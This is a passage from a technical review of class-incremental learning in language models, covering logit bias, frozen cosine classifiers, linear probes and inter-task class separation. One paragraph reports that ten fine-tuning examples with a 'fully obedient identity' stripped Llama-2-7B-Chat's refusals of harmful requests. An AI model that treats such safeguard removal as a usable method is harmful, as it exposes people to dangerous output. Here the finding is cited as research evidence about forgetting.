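Leaving the old classes out of the loss creates a different problem, because the loss then can't set the overall level of one task's logits relative to another's. Suppose the banking task gives a message the logits 2.1 and 1.4. Adding 5 to both leaves their softmax probabilities at 67% and 33%, so a loss that covers only these two classes doesn't change. The level matters in CIL, where the model chooses among classes from all tasks, but not in TIL. The scale of the logits can also differ between tasks, because a task with easily separated classes, or one that trains for longer, may end up with larger logits.

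This could explain why training with the loss over current classes still scores 24 points below joint training on TACRED. To fix this, Liu and Huang gave all the tasks a common reference point, an "Other" class whose logit is always zero. They also trained each task on negative examples that belong to none of its classes. From these, the output layer learns to keep a task's logits below zero on unrelated text and to raise the correct class's logit above zero on the task's own text. This closed 18 of the 24 points on TACRED and nearly all of the remaining gap on MAVEN.

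The value of the reference logit hardly matters as long as it stays fixed. In a version of the MAVEN test where the model must also detect which words are events, values from −10 to 10 all gave scores between 60.2% and 61.6%. Letting training adjust the value reduced the score to 56.5%. But the method needs suitable negative examples. Liu and Huang took theirs from unlabelled words and word pairs in the same sentences, which a dataset with one label per sentence, such as CLINC150, doesn't provide.

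### Are the old weight vectors too short?

A logit is the dot product of a class's weight vector and the features, so a new class can get a higher logit if its weight vector is longer or points more nearly in the direction of the features. Many output layers also add a constant, called a bias term, to each class's logit, and this can favour new classes too.

Early work on image models emphasised the length of each class's weight vector in the output layer. According to Masana and colleagues, Hou and colleagues observed in 2019 that new classes have longer vectors than old ones. Masana and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiments, where new classes also had higher bias terms. In *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, Yue Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019) also located the bias towards new classes in the final layer, and corrected it by rescaling and shifting the new classes' logits.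 Freezing the encoder does not remove the difference in length. In *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Lesort, George and Rish (2021) trained only the output layer on top of a frozen image network, and the last two of ten classes still ended up with clearly longer vectors.

Zheng and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models and did not find it. After sequential fine-tuning on CLINC150, Pythia-410M's weight vectors for new classes were not longer than those for old classes, and BERT-large's were shorter.

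The weight vectors for old classes had changed direction relative to the features. When the model finished a task, Zheng and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each of that task's weight vectors and the average features of each class in the dataset. They repeated the measurement after later tasks and averaged the absolute differences. The average change was large, and it was even larger when they froze the encoder, so changing features cannot be the main cause.

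The same thing happens in the worked example. The "card lost" vector grows slightly, from length 1 to 1.02, but its cosine similarity to the lost-card message drops from 0.32 to 0.14. The "weather" vector is only 0.35 long, but its cosine similarity to that message is 0.80, so it scores higher. Each new text adds to the old vector a small component pointing away from the cone, which mostly turns the vector instead of shortening it.

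The measure averages absolute changes, so it doesn't show whether a task's vectors all turned away from the features together, which leaves TIL unharmed, or lost their arrangement relative to one another, which harms it.

It is unclear why the image and language results differ. Most of the image experiments trained the encoder from scratch, and many used replay. The features may also be arranged differently, or the weight vectors may start at different lengths. None of these studies varied these factors one at a time.

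### Freezing the output layer step by step

If displaced weight vectors cause the failure, holding them in place should prevent it. Zheng and colleagues tested this on CLINC150 with Pythia-410M and no stored examples. They used a *cosine classifier*, in which a class's logit depends only on the angle between its weight vector and the features, and the lengths of both drop out. Here is CIL accuracy after the last of 15 tasks:

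| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 5.97% |
| Encoder frozen | 6.08% |
| Old class weights frozen | 64.28% |
| Both frozen | 62.72% |
| Brief warm-up, then both frozen | 75.96% |
| The same, with future classes allocated in advance | 84.51% |

Freezing the encoder makes almost no difference, and accuracy stays just below the 6.7% a model would get by classifying only examples from its last task correctly. Freezing the weight vectors of the old classes raises accuracy by 58 points, even though the encoder keeps changing. In this experiment, changes to those vectors therefore account for most of the failure.

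During the warm-up, the whole model trains for three passes through the first task's data. This adapts its features to the kind of text in the dataset before Zheng and colleagues permanently freeze the encoder. Allocating future classes means creating all 150 weight vectors at the start. During the first task, the 140 unused classes are wrong answers for every text, so training turns their vectors away from the first task's features. When their own tasks begin, these classes already have low logits on the first task's texts. Allocating them this way requires developers to know in advance how many classes will arrive, which the bank in the opening example would not.

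Zheng and colleagues call the combination SEQ\*, whether or not it includes the advance allocation. It is accurate and takes little compute. Each new task requires training about 10,000 weights instead of 400 million, and the whole sequence took 24 minutes, compared with 68 to 199 minutes for five methods that generate artificial examples of old tasks. The best of those methods reached 47.09% accuracy.

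### Why freezing also needs the cosine classifier

With an ordinary linear output layer, warm-up and freezing reach only 19.06%. Once the encoder and the old weights are frozen, an old text's logits for the old classes cannot change. The failure must therefore come from new classes whose logits are too high, as in Liu and Huang's experiment with frozen old weights. A cosine classifier caps these logits because no cosine exceeds 1.

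The same recipe with a linear layer scores 98.04% in TIL, 79 points higher than in CIL, although the encoder and the old class weights have not changed since the model learned those classes. The two scores may come from separate training runs, but so large a gap is consistent with the idea that the logits keep their order within each task while their overall size comes to differ between tasks.

Using a cosine classifier alone does not help either. Sequential fine-tuning with one scores 5.97%, lower than with a linear layer, for which Zheng and colleagues report both 9.26% and 12.26%. A cosine classifier ignores the length of each weight vector, but training can still change the vector's direction. The gradient turns the vector of each wrong class away from the current text, so if old and new texts share a direction, the vector of an old class also turns away from the old texts.

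Lesort and colleagues found the same combination effective on images. They compared several output layers on frozen encoders, with and without a mask that lets each example update only the weights of its own class. The mask helped most with a cosine layer, and this pairing beat every other layer they trained by gradient descent on new classes.

An output layer normally learns to tell two classes apart partly by lowering each one's logit on the other's examples. Their mask protects old classes by blocking those changes, but this also weakens the layer's ability to tell classes apart. On Core50, a dataset of 50 household objects, the mask cut a linear layer's accuracy from 76% to 27% when they trained it on all the classes at once.

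### Where SEQ\* does less well

SEQ\* relies on the frozen features being good enough for every later task. On Few-NERD it scores 28%, while CPFD, which keeps training the encoder, scores 35%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model needs new knowledge for Few-NERD because the dataset has fine-grained types such as "airport" and "hotel".

Freezing old weights also works poorly when classes in different tasks overlap. Topic3 puts "Sci/Tech" in one task and "Computers & Internet" in another, and the model cannot adjust the first class when it learns the second. SEQ\* scores 50.8% on this dataset, or 70.6% with future classes allocated in advance. LAMOL, which generates artificial examples of old tasks, scores about 74%.

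The results also depend on the choice of model. With the smallest GPT-2, SEQ\* reaches 4.6% on CLINC150, or 10.2% with advance allocation, because the training loss hardly falls with a cosine layer. AdapterCL, which trains a small module for each task and then predicts the task, reaches 71.6% with the same model. With GPT-2-large, SEQ\* reaches 73.0%, or 87.9% with advance allocation.

With BERT, Zheng and colleagues used a linear layer and stored one example of each class. Freezing only the old weights gave 78.1% on CLINC150, compared with 69.3% for the full SEQ\* recipe, and allocating classes in advance did not help. The same kind of layer had failed in Pythia without stored examples. One stored text per old class may be enough to keep the logits of new classes low, because training then lowers them on that text.

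The linear layer also does better on entity recognition. On OntoNotes5, another entity dataset, SEQ\* scores 67% with a linear layer and 29% with a cosine one. Most words in a sentence are not entities, and Zheng and colleagues argue that these words act as old examples. These non-entity words also supply the kind of negative examples that Liu and Huang's reference point depends on.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

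Other methods let the bias develop and then remove it. The best-known is BiC (bias correction), introduced by Yue Wu and colleagues. It leaves the old logits unchanged and replaces each new logit z with αz + β, using the same α and β for all new classes. After training on a task, it freezes the network and fits α and β on a small held-out set of old and new examples. If every new logit is too high by the same amount, β can remove the error completely, but β cannot help when the error varies from text to text. BiC also requires stored examples of the old classes.

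Logit adjustment makes the correction during training. *D3Former* (2022), an image classifier, adds to each class's logit an offset proportional to the logarithm of that class's share of the training data. New classes get larger offsets, so the network does not have to learn high logits for them. If no old examples are stored, the old classes' share is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, which removes those classes from the softmax and leaves a loss over the current classes only.

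Masana and colleagues compared several corrections on CIFAR-100, with five tasks of 20 classes and 2,000 stored images. Plain replay scored 40.9% after the last task.

| Method | How it corrects the bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | Picks the class whose stored examples have the nearest average features | 43.5% |
| IL2M | Rescales old classes' probabilities using averages saved when they were new | 45.6% |
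| BiC | Rescales and shifts the new logits | 45.7% |
| LUCIR | Uses a cosine classifier and pushes similar classes apart | 47.3% |
| EEIL | Ends each task with extra training on equal numbers of old and new examples | 47.6% |

Bias-correction methods improve on plain replay by three to seven points. The two most accurate, LUCIR and EEIL, still favoured recent tasks, while BiC overcorrected and favoured old ones. Removing the bias doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can still confuse an old class with a new one if it has never learned a boundary between them. When Masana and colleagues built a sequence from six very different image datasets, the bias-correction methods had no clear advantage over plain replay.

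A cosine classifier can also be biased when old and new training data differ in a way unrelated to class. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) analyses image classifiers that replay artificial pictures of old classes alongside real pictures of new ones. The weight vectors of the new classes then point partly in the direction that distinguishes real pictures from artificial ones. At test time, the feature vector of a real picture from an old class also has a component in that direction, and if this component is large enough, the picture gets a higher cosine with a new class than with its own. Equalising the vectors' lengths cannot prevent this, because the error is in their angles. Methods that replay generated text could have the same problem if the text differs consistently from what users write.

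## Does the language model forget, or only its classifier?

An output layer can stop predicting old classes even when the encoder never changes. In ordinary sequential fine-tuning the encoder changes as well, so either part could cause a wrong answer on a text from an old class. A better output layer could recover the lost accuracy only if the encoder's features still separate the old classes.

### How a linear probe works

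Researchers use a *linear probe* to test whether the language model has forgotten the old classes or only its classifier has. They freeze the encoder after the last task, discard its output layer, and train a new linear classifier on its features using labelled examples of the old classes. A linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries, so it does little processing. If the new classifier labels test texts accurately, the features still contain the information that separates the classes.

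Suppose a model scores 20% after sequential fine-tuning, a probe on its encoder scores 80%, and joint training reaches 90%. The output layer then accounts for 60 of the 70 lost points and the encoder for the other 10. Those 10 points may reflect what the encoder never learned as well as what it forgot.

The probe itself learns from labelled examples, and it may do well by using features that the encoder did not learn from the earlier tasks. A good study therefore also probes the encoder before any fine-tuning.

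### BERT after five datasets

A BERT classifier trained on several datasets in turn could score almost zero on the first one, but d'Autume and colleagues found in 2019 that replaying 100 stored examples after every 10,000 new ones largely prevented this. At 32 examples per training step, each replay takes about four steps. In *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) doubted that four steps could restore knowledge the model had really lost.

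They trained BERT without replay on the same five datasets, which have 33 classes in total: news topics (AGNews), encyclopedia categories (DBPedia), question topics (Yahoo), and Amazon and Yelp reviews, which share five rating classes. After BERT had learned all five, they trained a separate linear probe for each dataset. The probes' average accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.8% across four training orders, compared with 78.9% for a model trained on all the datasets together.

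Probes on a BERT that was never fine-tuned average 60.7% on the same datasets. Training on all the datasets together therefore adds about 18 points, and sequential fine-tuning keeps 14 to 16 of those points.

The average hides large differences between datasets. On DBPedia, the probe never loses more than 0.7 points compared with fine-tuning on that dataset alone. On Yahoo, it loses 7.6 and 10.7 points in the two training orders where three other datasets come after it.

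Tao and colleagues repeated the test on ten other models. Averaged over datasets and orders, the loss compared with separate fine-tuning is about nine points for BERT-tiny, three for the base model and two for BERT-large. They found that architecture made little difference among models of similar size.

BERT was also trained on four question-answering tasks, in which the model marks where the answer starts and ends in a passage. New probes again did much better than the original output layer, but that layer's scores never fell to zero. All four tasks use the same two outputs, start and end, so neither goes unused while the model learns a new task.

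### Forgetting within tasks and between them

To explain why probes do well while classifiers fail, Tao and colleagues divide forgetting into two kinds. In *intra-task forgetting*, the encoder stops producing features that separate the classes within an old task. In *inter-task forgetting*, the features of different tasks come to overlap, so the output layer cannot determine which task a text belongs to. They found little intra-task forgetting and a lot of inter-task forgetting.

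To study how features move, they described each class by a cone. A cone with axis c and threshold δ contains every vector whose cosine similarity to c is at least δ, so a higher δ makes the cone narrower. For each class, they looked for the narrowest cone that covers at least 95% of its training examples.

Tao and colleagues then trained BERT on AGNews, followed by 30,000 Amazon reviews. Before the Amazon training, they found each news article's nearest neighbours within its class. Afterwards, they checked whether the article and those neighbours still made similar angles with the axis of the class's cone. The correlation was about 0.5 for one of the four news classes and between 0.72 and 0.84 for the others. They conclude that the features of an old class rotate together and largely keep their arrangement. This measure is indirect, since two vectors can make the same angle with an axis while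 lying on opposite sides of it, and the probes are better evidence that the classes stay apart.

Their evidence for overlap between tasks is a set of two-dimensional plots in which the features of old texts move into the region of the new task. Replay separates the two groups again. When BERT replayed stored examples after every 30,000 Amazon reviews, the output layer's weight vectors hardly moved, but the cones of the news classes rotated towards their own weight vectors and those of the Amazon classes moved away from theirs. Both movements became smaller with each round of replay.

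A logit depends on the angle between a weight vector and the features, and either can move, so this result may not conflict with the finding that old weight vectors move away from the features. Zheng and colleagues gave the output layer a learning rate 100 times higher than the encoder's, which makes its weights more likely to move far. Tao and colleagues measured movement during brief rounds of replay, not over a whole sequence of tasks.

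### Separate probes or one probe for all classes

Separate probes test only whether the features distinguish classes within each task, which is all TIL requires. Suppose the features of "card lost" texts came to coincide exactly with those of "weather" texts, and those of "balance" texts with those of "alarm" texts. A banking probe and a weather-and-alarm probe could both score 100%, but if the four classes were equally common, no classifier could score above 50% on all four together. Tao and colleagues' probe scores therefore can't show whether BERT's features would support CIL. Their plots can't show this either, because they reduce 768 dimensions to two, and groups that overlap in a plot may be separable in the full space.

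A single probe over all the classes tests whether the model's features can tell apart classes from different tasks, as CIL requires. The same probe is at least as accurate under TIL, as is any fixed network scored both ways.

Zheng and colleagues used this stricter probe. As their models learned the 15 tasks of CLINC150, the accuracy of the original classifier fell from about 98% to 10%, while the probe's accuracy barely changed after the second task. The table gives their final results for Pythia-410M. L2KD and both versions of LAMOL replay generated examples of old tasks, and SEQ\* is the freezing recipe, here with future classes allocated in advance.

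| Training method | CLINC150, own classifier | CLINC150, probe | FewRel, own classifier | FewRel, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 91.05% | – | 52.18% |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 9.26% | 91.08% | 13.43% | 77.39% |
| L2KD | 22.48% | 90.88% | 37.08% | 76.57% |
| LAMOL, general token | 35.43% | 91.42% | 28.10% | 81.09% |
| LAMOL, task-specific tokens | 43.37% | 91.30% | 28.44% | 81.54% |
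| SEQ\* | 84.51% | 91.12% | 61.99% | 77.47% |

On CLINC150, the methods' accuracies differ by 75 points, but the probe's accuracy differs by only about half a point between them. Nearly all of the gap between the methods must therefore come from how well they use the features.

The CLINC150 probe scores 91% before the model has seen any of the tasks. There may have been little left to learn, so the final score is weak evidence that the encoder remembers what it learned. FewRel, a dataset of relations, is a better test. Its probe score rises by 25 points during sequential fine-tuning, so the encoder has learned something and kept it. SEQ\* trains the encoder only on the first task, then freezes it, and ends with almost the same probe score. The first task alone can therefore produce about the same gain, and the seven later tasks add little or nothing overall.

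Kim, Lee and colleagues report joint-training scores of 96% to 97% on CLINC150 and about 95.5% on FewRel. If these scores are the upper limit, the output layer accounts for roughly 82 of the points lost on CLINC150 and the encoder for five or six. On FewRel, the output layer accounts for about 64 and the encoder for about 18. These figures are rough because they combine two studies, but they suggest that the encoder matters more when the task is further from what pre-training provides.

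### What pre-training contributes

Pythia's developers released copies of the models saved at many points during pre-training, which let Zheng and colleagues measure what pre-training adds. They probed versions with 0, 16, 128, 1,000, 10,000 and 143,000 steps of pre-training, before and after sequential fine-tuning.

Even the versions that started from random weights, with no pre-training, had high probe accuracy on CLINC150 after sequential fine-tuning. Particular words often reveal a customer's intent, and a random network can preserve enough information about those words for a linear classifier to use. On FewRel, pre-training made a considerable difference. Sequential fine-tuning raised probe accuracy at nearly every stage of pre-training, so Zheng and colleagues credit the Transformer architecture as well as pre-training for the encoder's resistance to forgetting.

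Before fine-tuning, more pre-training did not always improve probe accuracy, which fell during the first 128 steps and then rose. It fell again between 10,000 steps and the end of pre-training, but only in the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters. Fine-tuning removed this second drop.

### Evidence that the encoder does forget

Less reassuringly, Wu and colleagues had found in 2022 that sequential fine-tuning caused an obvious drop in accuracy in both the middle and the last layers of BERT, compared with replay and joint training. They measured accuracy at each of the 12 layers after each task by averaging the features of every class and assigning each test text to the class with the nearest average.

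The most fragile layers differ between models. AI-SCHOLAR's summary of the study, *Comparing Prior Learning Language Models In Continuous Learning*, reports that ALBERT's hidden layers were more vulnerable than BERT's or RoBERTa's, possibly because ALBERT's layers share weights. This fits ALBERT's TIL score of 15% on CLINC150 after sequential fine-tuning, compared with 51% for BERT.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of probe. Zheng and colleagues compared four kinds of probe and found that a trained linear classifier did best and a nearest-average classifier worst. The class averages lie in the same narrow cone as the features, so they are close together and easy to confuse. A modest change in the features could therefore lower a nearest-average score while leaving a linear probe's score almost unaffected. But Wu and colleagues still found a drop, even though they computed the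 averages from the test texts themselves, which should have raised their scores.

Zheng and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues also found that, at the end of the sequence, BERT kept much of its ability to represent old classes but its classifier could no longer recognise them.

Zheng and colleagues also found cases where training damaged the encoder. When they trained BERT with a cosine output layer, the probe's accuracy fell significantly. In entity recognition, sequential fine-tuning produced a worse encoder than methods that froze the encoder or penalised changes in its outputs. Gradients pass through the output layer into the encoder during training, so a poor choice of output layer can harm the features as well.

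Other work also points to the upper layers. *Investigating Forgetting in Pre-Trained Representations Through Continual Learning* (2023) tested BERT's general knowledge of language, such as tense and the number of a verb's subject, as it learned a series of tasks. Most of the change in this knowledge was in layers 6 to 12. Some of the change was improvement. Training on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, helped BERT recognise paraphrases. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* likewise found that the deeper layers of image networks accounted for a disproportionate share of forgetting.

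*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) measures forgetting in both the output layer and the encoder of one network. After ten tasks, the network's accuracy on the first task was zero at the output layer. A probe on the encoder's final layer still scored 46.8%, down about a quarter from 61.6% just after the network learned that task. Probes on the two earliest layers scored slightly higher than before.

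Fine-tuning can affect a model's knowledge of facts differently from its knowledge of classes. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) probed BERT for facts about how things are related and found that fine-tuning made it forget some of them. How much it forgot depended on the training objective but not on the size of the dataset.

### The data that the probe needs

The main objection to all these probes is that they use data the continual learner doesn't have. A probe over all the classes is trained on examples of "card lost" and "weather" together, so it can place a boundary between them, which the original output layer never could. Zheng and colleagues note that they had to mix the training data of all the tasks because the probe's accuracy otherwise dropped significantly. The features are the same either way, so the probe's success depends on being trained on the old data again.

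A probe score of 91% is therefore an upper limit for a linear output layer trained with all the old data. It shows that the information is present, but a model learning in sequence may not be able to use it. Measuring how close a method can get without old data requires a separate test. SEQ\* comes within seven points of the probe on CLINC150 but falls 15 points short on FewRel, even with the total number of classes known in advance.

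Retained features are still useful if some old examples become available. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari and colleagues (2022) argue that a drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily make a representation less useful, and that rapid recovery from a few old examples is worth measuring in its own right. By that standard, BERT lost much less in Tao and colleagues' experiments than its almost-zero scores suggest.

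### Lost knowledge or lost access?

Researchers have asked the same question about facts and skills in larger models. A probe can learn the answers from its own training data. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoid this weakness with a recovery test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*.

One experiment used 200,000 fictional people, each with six facts such as a birthday and a university. A language model first learned statements about 100,000 of them and then learned to answer questions about the same people. Within 150 steps of training on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

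To find out whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers took copies of it from different points in training, briefly fine-tuned each copy on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. This fine-tuning couldn't teach a copy the birthdays of the people it was tested on, so a model that had lost those facts would score close to zero. Accuracy after the fine-tuning stayed near 100% during the 150 steps in which accuracy without it collapsed, and it was still 96% at the end of the new task. The model had kept almost all the facts but lost the ability to answer questions with them. Zheng, Cai and colleagues call this *spurious forgetting*.

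The evidence from safety training is more ambiguous. Ten training examples that gave Llama-2-7B-Chat a new, fully obedient identity cut its rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to zero, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. A model could not guess thousands of birthdays it had never learned, but it might learn to refuse from ten examples even without earlier safety training, so the recovery may not mean that the original training survived.

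In the biography experiment, unlike in CIL, the model answers the same kinds of question in both tasks, and no fixed set of old classes competes with a new one. But the experiment shows that most of a sudden fall in accuracy can be reversible even when the whole network keeps training.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues traced the loss of access to weight changes in the bottom layers and the input embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens. Freezing the bottom layers raised final accuracy on the first group from 11% to 44%, while EWC reached 13% at best. Replaying 20% of the old data reached 77%. Probes can still find the most damage in higher layers, because a small shift near the input passes through every later layer and can grow. Probes measure where information becomes hard to read, which may not be where the responsible weights changed.

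Freezing layers can reduce accuracy when new tasks bring new knowledge. In a test where Pythia-410M learned new concepts over ten tasks, its accuracy on the material it had trained on was 36% without freezing, 42% with two layers frozen after the first task, and 30% with six layers frozen from the start.

Changing the prompt can test whether a model still has access to an ability it seems to have lost, without any retraining. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kotha and colleagues in which a different prompt restored capabilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so it cannot have taught the model anything permanent. According to *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), Kotha and colleagues explain that fine-tuning skews the model's inference about which task it is facing. A similar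 problem occurs in class-incremental learning, where a model may still be able to choose among the banking classes but treat a banking message as a weather request.

Some results suggest that the language model itself forgets. The same 2025 review lists a study by Luo and colleagues in which continual fine-tuning reduced domain knowledge and reasoning, and larger models forgot more. Tao and colleagues found that larger models forgot less, but they measured how well features separate a few known classes, and a larger model has more general ability to lose. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) examined ten open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, and reports that representations collapse in parts of the middle and deep layers. It uses centered kernel alignment, among other tools, to measure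 how similar a layer's features are before and after training. Low similarity shows that the features have changed, but a recovery test or a probe would still be needed to measure how much of the old information was lost.

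## Why is it hard to separate classes never trained together?

The linear probes were trained on labelled texts from all the tasks at once, which a model learning in sequence never gets. Such a model learns to tell "card lost" from "balance", and later "weather" from "alarm". It is never trained to tell "card lost" from "weather", so it can fail in CIL even if it keeps everything it has learned.

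This is the problem of *inter-task class separation*. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (2023) defines it as the difficulty of drawing boundaries between new and old classes without the old training data, and treats it as separate from catastrophic forgetting. Masana and colleagues call it inter-task confusion. Khademi Nori and Kim (2024), in *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, object to calling it forgetting, because the model never learned to distinguish these classes.

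They also prove that a classifier over many classes is equivalent to a set of two-class classifiers, one for each pair of classes. The 150 classes of CLINC150 form 11,175 pairs. If the dataset is split into 15 tasks of ten classes, only 675 of those pairs, or 6%, share a training phase. TIL depends only on those 675 pairs, while CIL depends on all 11,175.

### A feature that works only within a task

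Suppose task A contains the classes "cancel a card" and "order a card", and task B contains "cancel insurance" and "order insurance". Within each task, the verb is enough to find the right class. Every text in task A is about a card, so the word "card" doesn't help reduce the training loss, and the same is true of "insurance" in task B. A model that relies only on the verb is always right in TIL, but in CIL "please cancel my card" fits both "cancel" classes equally well, so the model can only pick between them at random and is right half the time.

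A pre-trained encoder probably represents the difference between cards and insurance before any fine-tuning. The output layer could use that difference, but neither task trains it to. For finer distinctions, the encoder may also lack the features needed to tell the classes apart.

*Learning Robust Representations for Continual Relation Extraction via Adversarial Class Augmentation* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in BERT models that identify the relation between two things in a sentence. If the first task contains "child" but no other family relation, a model can recognise "child" just by noticing that both are people. This shortcut fails when a later task adds "father", which also relates two people.

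One study tested two replay methods, EMAR and RP-CRE, on FewRel and TACRED, with ten tasks and ten stored examples per relation. Across 50 task orders, it recorded every case in which a relation's F1 score fell by more than ten points after a single new task. In 81% to 92% of these cases, the new task contained at least one of the five relations most similar to the one whose score fell. With relations spread randomly over ten tasks, this would happen by chance about 41% of the time.

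Another test used the model's features for each relation, once it had learned that relation, to retrieve more examples of it from the whole test set. For the third of FewRel relations that suffered the most forgetting, RP-CRE's features were too coarse from the start, and 52% of the sentences it retrieved were correct, compared with 87% for a model trained on all the relations together.

Similar relations are harder for any model to tell apart, including one trained on all relations jointly. But RP-CRE scored 12 points below joint training on the most forgotten third of relations and only 2 points below it on the least forgotten third, so learning the relations in sequence made the difficulty much worse.

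To address this, Wang, Song and colleagues make each task harder when the model first learns it. They create extra classes, for example by swapping the two people in a "mother" sentence, so that the model can no longer identify the relation just from the presence of two people. This raised final accuracy by 0.9 to 2.0 points. With EMAR on FewRel, it added 2.8 points when the memory held five examples per relation, but only 0.7 when it held 20.

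### Why protecting old weights is not enough

Regularisation methods such as EWC protect what the model has already learned. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019) proved in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning* that even perfect protection cannot guarantee correct boundaries between old and new classes.

Let h be the features of a text from old class i, and let j be a new class. CIL requires w(i) · h > w(j) · h for every such text and every new class. But the text is available only during the old task, and w(j) does not exist until the new task, so training cannot check the inequality or deliberately make it true.

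Their example has four points with two features each. The first task contains (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and the model separates them with the weight vectors (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which it then keeps unchanged. The second task contains (0, −2) and (−3, −2), which the model separates with (1, 2) and (−1, 3). These are the logits of all four points:

| Point | True class | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | TIL answer | CIL answer |
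|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| (−3, −2) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 | 3 | 0 |

Lesort, Stoian and Filliat note that the model misclassifies the first point in CIL, but it also misclassifies the other three. Its CIL accuracy is therefore zero, although it has forgotten nothing and its TIL accuracy is 100%.

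A loss over all four classes can correct the errors on the two new points, because those points and the old weight vectors are both available during the second task. Suppose training changes the vector for class 2 to (1, −1). Then either (−2, 0) or (−1, −0.5) as the vector for class 3 would classify both new points correctly against all four classes. With (−2, 0), the old point (−1, 1) gets a logit of 2 for class 3 and 1 for its own class, so the model misclassifies it. With (−1, −0.5), the logit for class 3 is only 0.5, so the model classifies the old point correctly. The cross-entropy loss on the new points is lower for (−2, 0), so minimizing that loss would favor (−2, 0) even though it misclassifies the old point.

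Lesort (2020), in *Continual Learning*, gives a fuller version of the proof that treats two cases separately. In the first, the features already separate old classes from new ones, and only the output layer has to learn the boundary. With the new data alone, a learner can check that all the new points lie on one side of a proposed boundary. But if the learner moves a correct boundary past the new points, they still all lie on one side, now together with the old points. The learner can't tell the two boundaries apart without the old data.

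In the second case, the encoder has to learn new features before any flat boundary can separate the classes. The features it learns for the new task may not distinguish that task from the old one, and without the old texts it can't learn the ones that would. Even if the new features happen to distinguish the tasks, nobody can check this, because the old texts aren't available to run through the changed encoder.

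Lesort, Stoian and Filliat tested the argument on three image datasets in sequence: handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters. With the task identity, EWC and two other regularisation methods clearly beat plain sequential fine-tuning. Without it, they did almost as badly as fine-tuning, though one EWC variant did somewhat better. Replaying 100 stored images per class worked well in both settings. The researchers had tuned EWC's strength for the setting with task identities, which could have disadvantaged it in the other. But in the 2020 thesis, Lesort chose the best of eight strengths for each model, and without the task identity the networks still forgot the first task almost immediately.

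### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't set a limit on accuracy. The untrained boundaries may turn out to be right.

Khademi Nori and Kim hypothesise that methods which only prevent forgetting cannot exceed an accuracy of 100% divided by the number of tasks. A model that was perfect within each task but picked the task at random would get this score. Their image results are consistent with the limit, which is 10% for CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. EWC reached 8.4%, and two other regularisation methods also stayed below 10%. However, they acknowledge that some of Masana and colleagues' results exceed the limit.

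Pre-trained language models far exceed this limit. In Liu and Huang's experiment, a frozen BERT trained with a loss over only the current classes reached 68.5% on MAVEN in five tasks, where the limit would be 20%. That loss never compared classes from different tasks, so pre-training had evidently placed many of them far enough apart for separately learned weight vectors to work together. The same method did much less well on TACRED, so how much pre-training helps depends on the classes.

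Khademi Nori and Kim also prove that a model which minimises only the within-task losses is not optimal for CIL. But they assume that the within-task loss and the total loss have different minima, which is close to assuming the conclusion. If the features separate the tasks well, one set of weights may come close to minimising both.

Lesort's version of the proof also assumes that whatever the method remembers "does not model the past distribution". The proof doesn't apply to replay, which violates this assumption by storing texts that are a sample of the old data. Replay with generated text violates it to the extent that the generator is accurate, and methods that store each class's average features violate it too. Khademi Nori and Kim similarly conclude that classifiers can avoid the difficulty by modelling each class separately, since they then need no pairwise comparisons during training.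 The best of these classifiers scored 49.5% on CIFAR-100, close to the 54.1% of joint training.

Even ordinary weight vectors can carry some information about old data. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) describes *neural collapse*, in which long training draws the features of each class towards their average and aligns the class's weight vector with that average. A frozen weight vector may then roughly record where the old class's features were. This could help explain why SEQ\*, which freezes old weights and stores no texts, does so well on CLINC150.

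SEQ\* can allocate future classes in advance, so the new classes' weight vectors already exist during the old task. This weakens another step of the proof, but it still gives no guarantee, because those vectors change again when their own task begins.

### How much accuracy depends on features that separate tasks?

Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, tried to measure how much performance suffers when an encoder never learns to separate tasks. They trained image networks from scratch on CIFAR-100, replaying stored images, and compared two losses. One was the standard cross-entropy over all the classes seen so far. The other computed a separate cross-entropy within each task and averaged the results, so the encoder had no incentive to learn features that distinguish tasks.

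After each task, they froze the encoder and trained the output layer on equal numbers of stored images from every class, with all the classes competing. Both versions therefore had an output layer that had compared old classes with new ones. Only the training of their encoders differed. These are the final CIL accuracies, in per cent:

| Stored images per class | 10 tasks, loss over all classes | 10 tasks, loss within tasks | 20 tasks, loss over all classes | 20 tasks, loss within tasks |
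|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| 20 | 40.6 | 34.8 | 34.2 | 26.8 |
| All | 66.8 | 56.6 | 67.0 | 51.8 |

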